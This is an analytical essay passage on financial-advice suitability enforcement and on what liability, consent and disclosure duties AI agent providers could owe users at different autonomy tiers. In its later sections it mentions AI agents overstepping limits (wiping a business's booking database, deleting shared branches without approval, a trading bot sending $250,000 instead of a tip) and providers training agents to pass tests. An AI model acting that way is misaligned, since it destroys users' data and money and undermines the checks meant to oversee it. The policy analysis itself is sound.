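In December 2011, the FSA fined HSBC £10.5 million over advice given by its subsidiary NHFA, which helped elderly people pay for long-term care. NHFA had advised 2,485 customers, with an average age of nearly 83, to put their money into investments such as bonds linked to funds. Customers were supposed to keep these for at least five years, longer than some of them were expected to live. An outside firm reviewed a sample of customer files and found unsuitable sales in 87% of them. HSBC expected to pay about £29.3 million in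 compensation.

The files made it fairly obvious that the product didn't suit these customers' time horizons. Santander, by contrast, failed to find out what its customers wanted. In March 2014, the FCA fined the bank £12.4 million, partly because its advisers hadn't properly assessed how much risk customers were willing to take or considered their personal circumstances. The bank had also promised some customers regular checks on whether their investments still suited them, but hadn't carried them out. It agreed to contact the affected customers.

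The regulator found the problem by sending mystery shoppers, people who posed as customers. A review of files alone might have missed it, because an adviser can ask about risk carelessly and still record an answer that looks sound.

The SEC's early cases under Regulation Best Interest concern both risk and cost. The first came in June 2022, when the SEC accused Western International Securities and five of its brokers of recommending about $13.3 million of high-risk bonds to retirees and other customers. The bonds' issuer had described them as suitable only for people with substantial financial resources.

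In February 2024, a subsidiary of the pension company TIAA settled a case over investment costs rather than risk. It had recommended retirement accounts with a standard menu of funds without properly telling customers that an optional feature of the account let them buy cheaper versions of some of the same funds. Nearly 6,000 customers paid more than $900,000 in extra costs. The firm gave up about $940,000 and paid roughly $100,000 in interest and a $1.25 million penalty.

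Automated advisers can fail without misjudging a customer. Robinhood's bots approved people who didn't meet the firm's criteria, whereas the problem with Charles Schwab's automated adviser was its portfolios. The service charged no advisory fee and put part of every client's money into cash. Schwab told clients that a disciplined method determined the amount. According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that the cash would earn clients less for the same risk in most market conditions. Schwab profited because its bank lent the cash at a higher rate than it paid clients.

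In June 2022, Schwab agreed to pay $187 million, made up of a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in profits and interest. A client could have answered every question honestly, been placed in the right risk category, and still received a worse portfolio than she should have. Testing only how the software sorted clients wouldn't have revealed this problem.

To help prevent such problems, ESMA's guidelines say firms should document what each algorithm is for, keep written test plans and results, and record every change. Firms should also be able to suspend the service if they find an error that is likely to produce unsuitable advice. These checks are probably better at catching mistakes than deliberate choices that earn the firm money, because an algorithm designed to put too much into cash is working as intended.

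In August 2025, the SEC announced a $19.5 million penalty against Vanguard Advisers for not adequately disclosing that its advisers could earn bonuses and raises partly by enrolling clients in a paid advice service. The case rested on an adviser's duty to tell clients about conflicts of interest, so the SEC didn't have to prove that the service was wrong for any particular client. Proving inadequate disclosure is much easier than going through thousands of client files, but it doesn't show how many clients would have been better off without the service.

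### What file reviews find

The share of bad advice varies enormously from one British review to another:

| Review | What the reviewers examined | Advice they judged unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| FCA, published in 2017 | 1,142 pieces of advice from 656 firms | 4.3% |
| FSA, published in 2013 | 231 mystery shopping visits to six large banks and similar firms | 11% |
| FCA, steelworkers' pension transfers | Files on advice to leave the British Steel Pension Scheme | 47% |
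| NHFA, 2011 | A sample of one firm's customers | 87% |

Most of the difference probably comes from where the reviewers looked. The 2017 review covered the advice industry broadly, while the reviews of NHFA and the steelworkers' advisers followed signs of trouble. Together, the reviews suggest that most advice is acceptable and bad advice is concentrated in particular firms and products, so a regulator that spread its inspections evenly would spend most of them on acceptable advice.

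In another 15% of visits, the mystery shoppers found that the adviser hadn't gathered enough information to know whether the advice was suitable. This is hard to detect from a file, because the adviser decides what goes into it.

The 2017 review judged 93.1% of the advice suitable, but found that firms had given customers acceptable information about matters such as their charges in only 52.9% of cases. A firm can therefore give good advice and document it badly. Bad advice in a file that looks good is harder to count, since reviewers would tend to mark it as suitable.

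When a regulator relies on files, firms have a reason to write them for the regulator rather than the client. An adviser who fears a complaint in ten years will add pages of warnings and generic reasons, which protect him but make the report harder for the client to read. ESMA's insistence that signed disclaimers don't reduce a firm's responsibility suggests that some firms had tried using them that way. Falsifying profiles, as happened at the Italian banks, is an extreme form of the same behaviour.

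### Whether penalties deter firms and advisers

For a firm that cares only about money, a penalty deters misconduct if the firm expects to lose more than it gains. The chance of getting caught has to be at least:

break-even chance = gain from the misconduct ÷ total payment if caught

TIAA's subsidiary paid about $2.29 million for misconduct that gained it about $0.94 million, so the misconduct would break even at a 41% chance of getting caught. For Schwab, counting the $52 million as its gain, the figure is 28%. Probably few firms expect a chance as high as 41%. The calculation leaves out legal costs and lost customers, which make getting caught more expensive, and it assumes that firms weigh up misconduct in advance. Still, it shows why making firms return only what they gained isn't enough, since misconduct would be profitable unless regulators caught it every time.

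Individual advisers often keep working in the industry after being caught for misconduct. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Egan, Matvos and Seru examined the records of all financial advisers registered in the US between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, so roughly 72% of the advisers caught were still in the industry a year later.

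The study counts settled customer disputes as misconduct, but a firm may settle a weak claim because it is cheaper than fighting. Some of the 7% may therefore have done nothing wrong. Including them should make repeat offending look rarer than it is, because innocent advisers are less likely to offend later. Records for most of these advisers were public, so customers could have looked them up, but disclosure alone didn't drive repeat offenders out.

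Better evidence that supervision works comes from Congress's decision, after the financial crisis, to move medium-sized investment advisers from the SEC to state regulators. In *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (2019), Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar compared these advisers with those who stayed under the SEC. Complaints against the advisers who moved rose to 30% to 40% above the usual rate.

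The rise in complaints was larger in states whose regulators had fewer resources, and among advisers who had past complaints or more conflicts of interest. These advisers owed their clients largely the same duties before and after the move, so the text of the rules can't explain the increase. Clients may have found it easier to complain to a state regulator, but that wouldn't explain why complaints rose most where regulators had the fewest resources. A duty seems to protect customers much better when someone is likely to check whether advisers are meeting it.

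Regulators often check whether advice was suitable only long after it was given. In 2017, nearly 8,000 members of the British Steel Pension Scheme gave up guaranteed pensions worth about £2.8 billion in total, many of them on bad advice. The FCA's redress scheme for them didn't open until February 2023. By then some of the advice firms had failed, and their clients had to rely on an industry-funded compensation scheme with a limit on each claim.

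New rules also take time to have an effect. Regulation Best Interest applied from June 2020, and the SEC brought its first case two years later. Compliance Week's *SEC bulletin tackles Reg BI care obligation FAQs* (2023) reports that SEC examiners were still listing shortcomings in how brokers followed the rule in January 2023. A slow case can still compensate customers and warn other firms, but it can't prevent the sales made in the meantime.

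### Reforms that make assessment cheaper

A full suitability assessment takes hours of an adviser's time, which costs too much for someone with a few thousand pounds to invest. Only about 9% of UK adults received regulated financial advice in a year, according to the FCA's 2024 survey. Many of the others leave their savings in cash for decades. Recent reforms try to reach them by reducing how much firms must find out about each customer.

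In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's governments agreed on new rules on retail investment. Firms would still have to assess suitability, but based on "proportionate and necessary" information, according to the European Parliament's *Deal on new measures to boost citizens’ investments in financial markets*. Advisers who recommended only diversified, simple and cost-efficient products would no longer have to assess the client's knowledge and experience, as A&O Shearman's *Council of EU and EP reach provisional agreement on proposed retail investment* reports. The negotiators also dropped a separate test of the client's best interests that the European Commission had wanted, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament EU Council agreement on retail investment package*.

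The exemption is sensible up to a point. A client who doesn't understand a derivative may lose far more than she thought possible, but one who misunderstands a low-cost fund of 1,500 companies will probably do about as well as one who understands it. Even a fund this simple could fall by 40%, so the deal kept the questions about a client's finances, ability to bear losses and risk tolerance.

The package would also have made firms show that their products were worth what they charged, and tightened the conditions under which advisers could accept payments from fund companies. The governments endorsed it, but on 12 November 2026 the Parliament unexpectedly voted, by a margin of 15, to reject the directive that contained most of these changes, according to Renew Europe's *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026). It approved only a separate regulation that makes the information sheets for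 investment products clearer.

Opponents had conflicting reasons. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026) reports that members of the Parliament saw too much bureaucracy and too little protection. Mulder's *EU Friday* (2026) blames lobbying by the fund industry. EFAMA, the industry's association, had complained that firms selling across borders would face "as many de facto regimes as there are supervisors willing to legislate". BETTER FINANCE, which represents investors, considered even the weakened deal better than the existing rules. Mulder's newsletter openly takes the investors' side, but the industry's complaint about differing national rules is reasonable in a single market.

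The existing version of Article 25 therefore still applies. The directive is now with the governments in the Council, according to EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026). Even if the Parliament had approved it, most of the changes wouldn't have applied until about the second quarter of 2029, according to Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy*. That would have been roughly six years after the Commission proposed them.

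In the UK, rules that the FCA published in December 2025, due to take effect in April 2026, allow authorised firms to offer "targeted support". A firm defines a group of customers with similar circumstances and prepares a suggestion that suits the group, such as a diversified fund for people who have no expensive debts and hold far more cash than they need for emergencies. The firm must check that a customer belongs to the group and tell her that the suggestion isn't based on a full assessment of her situation.

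A group suggestion will be wrong for some members. Whether it is still worthwhile depends on how often that happens and how much harm it does. A full assessment is worth its extra cost when:

share of members it doesn't suit × average loss to each of them > extra cost of a full assessment

Suppose targeted support costs £20 a customer and full advice costs £500. If targeted support gives 5% of customers the wrong suggestion, and full advice would catch all of those cases, the average loss from a wrong suggestion would have to exceed £480 ÷ 0.05 = £9,600 for full advice to be worth it for everyone. Someone with £5,000 to invest can't lose that much in an ordinary fund, but someone deciding whether to give up a guaranteed pension easily can. The FCA doesn't let firms use targeted support to recommend giving up such a pension.

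Both reforms are based on the view that a full assessment can cost more than the mistakes it prevents, but neither leaves customers to look after themselves. The EU's negotiators kept the questions about what a client can afford to lose, and the FCA still holds the firm responsible for designing customer groups and suggestions that fit together. It is too early to know whether targeted support leads to better results than leaving people without advice.

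### What the successful cases relied on

The cases against HSBC and TIAA's subsidiary would have been much harder to prove without detailed records. TIAA's customers mostly didn't know that a cheaper version of their funds existed, so few could have complained. Account data made it possible to work out what each had overpaid. ESMA wants firms to record even the advice that clients didn't follow, along with every change to a client's risk profile and the reason for it. It also recommends that firms flag profiles that changed in the days before a recommended purchase. If a firm adjusted profiles to fit its products, these records would contain evidence of it.

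It also mattered that the firm was responsible for ensuring its advice was suitable. NHFA's customers were mostly in their eighties and had to make a complicated decision about care. If signing a form had made customers responsible for the choice, NHFA could have used the signature to defend its advice in every case. Because it didn't, the FSA could assess whether the advice suited the customer, regardless of whether she had agreed to it.

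Reviewers who sample customer files can find unsuitable sales that the customers haven't noticed. Someone who buys an unsuitable fund in a rising market has no reason to complain, and someone who loses money may blame the market. Mystery shoppers can uncover what the files leave out, but they are expensive and can test only a few hundred conversations.

Compensation to customers probably did more than the fine to make bad advice expensive. HSBC expected to pay customers almost three times the amount of the fine, and the total rose with the number of people harmed and how much they had lost. Calculating it was fairly straightforward, because the investment a customer was sold and the safer one they should have had both had market prices.

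## Applying suitability duties to AI agent providers

A customer who bought an unsuitable fund can claim compensation from a firm that owed her a duty. If an agent wipes Omar's booking database and costs him $33,600, it is much less clear that anyone owes him anything. Whether he can recover the money depends mainly on his contract, product liability and agency law.

### Who pays when an agent causes a loss

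Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at the fees a customer paid over a recent period. If Omar pays $100 a month and the cap is one year's fees, he can recover at most $1,200, which is less than 4% of his loss. To recover even that, he has to show that the provider broke the contract. Courts in many countries can strike out unfair terms in consumer contracts, but Omar runs a business, so he gets less of this protection.

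Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer took care. In the United States, courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and they often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in such cases. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and suppliers can't exclude their liability by contract. Destroyed data counts as damage unless its owner used it professionally, so someone who lost ten years of family photographs could claim, but Omar couldn't. The claimant would still have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the provider would probably argue that nobody can expect much safety from a mode called "Bypass permissions".

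The law of agency determines when one person's actions bind another. An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense, because it can't owe duties or pay damages, and the law generally treats it as a tool. Statutes in most US states let software make binding contracts that no human has reviewed. A user whose agent books the wrong flight therefore probably owes the airline the fare. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own misleading answers, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it autonomously caused the harm.

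These rules stop people from blaming the agent, but they don't determine how a provider and a user should split the loss. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI agents in finance based partly on interviews, lists responsibility for errors among the most urgent unresolved issues.

### What a user consents to

A provider's simplest defence is that the user chose the tier. Robinhood lets customers connect AI agents to brokerage accounts and tells them, "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent" (Robinhood, 2026).

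This is sometimes fair. If Lena chose the aggressive tier knowing that the agent might wipe her test copy, she has no good reason to bill the provider for the ten minutes she spends rebuilding it. People often accept a risk to get something they want, and a law that ignored their consent could take away that option.

But financial law gives a customer's signature much more weight if she bought without advice than if the firm recommended the product. A signature may also carry no weight if nobody properly explained what was wrong with the purchase, as happened with many of the Italian banks' waivers.

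By this standard, users on the same tier may differ widely in how far they have consented to it. Someone who opened the settings, read that the agent could permanently delete her files and turned the tier on is like the unadvised customer. Someone who accepted the provider's invitation to move to a looser tier is closer to the advised one. Someone who never opened the settings has agreed to use the product, but not to that tier.

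Consent to a risk also doesn't cover every kind of mistake. An investor who accepts that her shares may fall hasn't agreed to let her broker buy the wrong shares. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. A user who lets an agent spend money accepts that it will make some poor purchases, but she has hardly accepted a mistake like that. The distinction is less clear when her instruction was ambiguous, as with the request to clean up old branches.

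Consent can also become outdated. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA, warns that agreeing once may not be enough when an agent then makes thousands of small decisions. It envisages revocable mandates with set limits. An autonomy tier could work this way if it expired after a few months or whenever the user connected a new account.

### Agents that trade

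When an agent trades, its autonomy tier also affects the risk to its user's money, so the financial rules may apply directly. In the summer of 2025, according to Quick and colleagues, OpenAI was training its ChatGPT Agent to refuse bank transfers. A year later, several brokers were letting customers hand their trading to an agent.

In May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents that can trade for them. The customer opens a separate account for the agent and deposits money in it. The agent can read all her Robinhood accounts but can trade only in the separate one. She can review each order beforehand or let the agent trade without asking, as LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) explains. Robinhood also offers a virtual credit card for agents, with a spending limit and optional approval of each purchase.

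These settings are effectively autonomy tiers, though they aren't called that. The separate account is also a good example of a limit that software enforces, because an agent that buys shares without borrowing can lose everything in that account but can't spend the rest of the customer's savings.

Customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, The Information reports, a small number next to Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. Many were experimenting, for example by having agents compete against each other. Robinhood soon let agents trade options, which its approval bots had let unqualified customers trade a few years earlier. It now lets customers build agents inside its own app, which ask for approval of trades by default, according to Finder. Webull, Public.com, eToro and Coinbase offer related services, but Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* notes that older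 brokers such as Schwab and E*TRADE are not among them.

*Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that in recent public contests with real money, most AI models lost money, traded too much and made very different decisions when given the same instructions. An agent that replaces its whole portfolio every week has an annual turnover rate of 52, far above the usual warning level of 6, and a broker who had recommended those trades would have to justify them.

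When an AI agent chooses investments, it is unclear whether anyone has a duty to check that they suit the customer. Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents, and it treats their decisions as the customer's own. The AI developer may not be registered as an adviser. If a retired teacher's agent put her rent money into a single volatile share, nobody may have had a duty to ask whether she could afford to lose it. Robinhood's position looks weaker for agents built in its own app, because it supplies them.

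Robinhood also has an interest in how often agents trade, because trading firms pay it to send them customers' orders. The Information points out that agents' orders may earn Robinhood less per trade than ordinary customers' orders, but could still raise its income by increasing the number of trades.

### What financial regulators have said

US regulators mainly say that the existing rules still apply. The SEC and FINRA both describe firms' obligations as technology-neutral, according to Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025). FINRA's guidance *GenAI* (2026) warns that agents may exceed the authority their user intended to give them, and that their reasoning may be hard to audit. It suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and record which model version they used.

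That guidance covers the tools brokers use themselves. FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* is closer to the case of a customer who brings her own agent, because it covers third parties that send orders straight to an investor's account. However, it warns against sellers who promise easy profits, and general-purpose AI models are not sold with that promise.

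In June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other House Democrats asked the SEC whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves a broker of any duties, when an AI developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether agents must act in their users' best interest. They requested answers by 31 July. As of 13 August, elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, had found no public reply.

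SEC chairman Paul Atkins doesn't think AI needs an entirely new set of rules. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, he has raised the possibility of rules on when trading software counts as a broker. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he praises the SEC's decision in the 1990s to let electronic trading systems register as brokers instead of meeting all the requirements for an exchange. Agents might eventually get a similar intermediate category.

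In the UK, the Mills Review uses the same five roles as Feng and colleagues, from operator to observer, to assess where the rules become hard to apply. It finds that the Consumer Duty works well when the human makes the decisions, is harder to apply when the human only approves what the AI has prepared, and is hardest to apply when the human only observes. The boundary of regulated advice becomes hard to apply at a lower level of autonomy, once an AI makes personal recommendations. About 26% of people in the review's research trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few realised that the usual routes to compensation wouldn't apply.

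Mills recommends that the FCA examine within three to six months whether such tools should fall under its rules. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the FCA to do so and to publish examples of good and poor practice.

The EU's guidance is narrower. ESMA (2026) published a briefing on algorithmic trading in February that touches on AI but mainly covers topics such as testing, outsourcing and pre-trade checks. It isn't binding, as CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explains. Controls like these can stop an agent from placing an excessively large order, but they don't establish whether its strategy suits the customer.

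Regulators also doubt that permission prompts can control fast trading. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that a person could not realistically review each action at the speed trading agents work, Adoni reports. The Bank is considering off-switches and automatic trading halts instead.

Suitability law has one advantage over other financial rules when applied to AI agents, which is that it doesn't require proof of intent. A regulator needs to show only that a recommendation lacked good grounds, so the main difficulty is deciding who made it. US law against spoofing (placing orders with the intention of cancelling them) does require intent, and LexBlog's lawyers doubt that this test fits an autonomous agent.

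### Three duties a provider could owe

Financial suitability rules don't cover agents that write code or sort email. A legislature that wanted similar protection for users of these agents could choose among three duties and apply different ones to different autonomy tiers.

| | Disclosure | Appropriateness check | Suitability duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Publish how often each tier goes wrong | Before unlocking a high tier, check that the user understands it and has basic safeguards | Recommend or preset only a tier that fits the user |
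| Who owes it | The company that designs the menu | The same company | Whoever recommends or presets the tier |
| Evidence of a breach | Outside testers get much worse results | Users got the tier without passing, or could pass by guessing | The tier conflicts with what the provider knew or should have asked |
| Main cost | Testing each new version | Users' time | Gathering facts about each user |
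| Likely failure | Users ignore the figures | Passing becomes a waiver | Providers stop giving advice |

Disclosure is the cheapest of these duties. If an agent at a given tier completes about 3,000 realistic test tasks without a serious mistake, the provider can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of serious mistakes on such tasks is below 1 in 1,000. If each task cost a hypothetical $2, testing four tiers every month would cost $288,000 a year. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a small startup might need a public body to run the tests.

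The company that designs the menu should owe this duty even if it uses another company's model. In the PocketOS accident, Anthropic supplied the model and Cursor supplied the agent. A tier's record depends on the model, the agent, and the permissions and checks around them. Outside testers would need tasks that the provider hasn't seen, because it could otherwise train the agent to pass them. Perhaps few users would read the results, but employers and insurers probably would. Even from accurate figures, Omar wouldn't learn that his week-old backup makes his risk unusually high.

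An appropriateness check would catch a backup that doesn't work, provided it tested the backup instead of asking the user whether he had one. Suppose the check takes five minutes and users' time is worth $30 an hour. It then costs $2.50 per user, so it is worthwhile if it prevents at least one $25,000 loss for every 10,000 users. That seems plausible for a tier that can erase a company's data, but not for one that only renames photos.

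A regulator could look for breaches by opening test accounts and trying to unlock the tier without a backup, or by guessing. The greater danger is that a provider would use every pass as proof that the user accepted all the risk. The law should therefore state that passing the check doesn't waive claims about defects, misleading figures or actions outside the tier's limits.

A suitability duty would go further. If the provider's software detected Omar's live database and old backup and then invited him to try the loosest tier, the provider would breach the duty by sending the invitation, even if the agent never deleted anything. If Omar had found the tier without encouragement, the provider wouldn't owe him this duty, but he would still have to pass the check.

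Suitability duties are harder to apply to defaults, because the provider presets one tier for millions of people. A $50 human review for each of a million users would cost $50 million. The FCA's targeted support offers a cheaper model, because the provider would only need to check which group a user belongs to. For example, it could preset automatic review for people whose projects have a recoverable history and a stricter tier for everyone else.

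The duty could also discourage useful advice. As in finance, a provider could avoid the duty by making no recommendations, and might stop warning people that their tier is too loose. Exempting advice to choose a tighter tier would remove most of that problem. Software that assesses users would also have to inspect their files and accounts, so the law should limit what the provider may collect and how long it may keep it.

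The case for a full suitability duty is strongest when the provider steers the user or the agent manages her savings. A user who picks her own autonomy tier for ordinary work probably needs only good figures and, for the highest tiers, a check.

### Where existing and proposed laws fit

The closest existing provision is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them if needed. People must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A provider would struggle to meet that last requirement with permission prompts alone, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved.

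Article 14 doesn't require a provider to ask whether a level of autonomy suits a particular user. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. This resembles an appropriateness check, except that the user's employer carries it out.

Most coding and email agents fall outside both articles, because the high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The Act has no separate category for agents, and a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed says it doesn't treat algorithmic trading as high-risk either. In July 2026, an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

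The main federal proposals in the US address dangerous models more than users' settings. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three bills that were pending in Congress in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. Such evaluations could supply some of the data for a disclosure duty if they tested each autonomy tier separately.

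The most relevant liability provision is in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could help the hotel guests if Omar's agent leaked their details. It might not cover Omar's lost bookings, because he chose the tier and doesn't appear to be a third party. The provision would therefore complement a duty to users rather than replace one.

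Regulators could draw on companies' own risk frameworks. Liu and colleagues recommend audit logs even for low-risk agents, off-switches for medium-risk ones and outside validation for high-risk ones. They also recommend that companies reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or surroundings change. But under their framework, companies assess their own agents, and the assessment gives users no right to compensation.

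### Objections from providers

A new model can make last month's test results obsolete, while a suitability file may stay useful for years, so providers could object that agents change too quickly for suitability duties. For common mistakes, providers can solve this by automatically testing each version before release. Testing doesn't work for rare disasters, because ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tasks without a failure, or $600,000 per tier at $2 a task. Providers should prevent those with fixed limits that still apply when the model changes, such as a ban on permanent deletion.

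The suitability duties apply when a user gets a tier or connects something new, so providers don't have to assess suitability every time an agent does something as minor as renaming a file. Someone whose agent does 5,000 small tasks a year might need only two or three checks.

Another objection is that users of AI agents don't deal with a licensed adviser. Advisers can ask follow-up questions, and a regulator can bar them from the industry. Financial regulators already hold firms responsible for advice given by software, so the lack of an adviser doesn't rule out a duty. The lack of a licence is a bigger problem, because a regulator can't withdraw permission that a provider never needed. General consumer law may be enough for disclosure. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can already act against deceptive claims by companies, which would include false figures about a tier. A suitability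 duty, however, would need a regulator with the staff to examine providers' records.

The most serious objection is that liability would make every tier too cautious. In the earlier example of the user who pays by use, the loose tier is worth $150 a month to her and earns its provider an extra $80. If better safeguards reduced the chance of a $100,000 loss to 1 in 1,000 a month, the expected loss would be $100 a month.

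| Who bears the loss | User's average gain | Provider's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| The user | $50 | $80 |
| The provider, always | $150 | −$20 |

Together they gain $130 either way, but a provider that always pays would rather withdraw the tier. It could raise the price by $30 to make the tier profitable again, but careful users would then pay for careless users' accidents. Some careful users might switch to a cheaper provider that accepts no liability.

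Finance largely avoids this problem by making firms pay for bad advice, not for every fall in the market. A provider could likewise be liable only if it published misleading figures, skipped a check or steered the user into an unsuitable tier. It would then have a reason to avoid these failures and could still offer the loose tier. But the user would have to prove the breach, while the provider holds most of the evidence.

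That evidence is still much better than an adviser's file. An adviser writes up a conversation afterwards and chooses what to include, while an agent can record each instruction, command and approval as it happens, along with the model version and the active tier. Robinhood says its support team can compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what the agent did. The lawyer Adoni interviewed expects the decisive question in early disputes to be whether anyone can reconstruct the events, and only then who is liable.

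Regulators could also search logs for a pattern, such as irreversible deletions soon after users are invited to loosen a tier, instead of sampling a few dozen files. But providers would have to keep the logs in a form that they can't quietly alter, and give users a copy. The new EU directive helps because a court can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume that a product was defective if the company refuses.

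Even a complete log can prove only that the agent deleted the shared branches and that nobody approved the command, not whether the programmer meant to include those branches when she asked for a clean-up.
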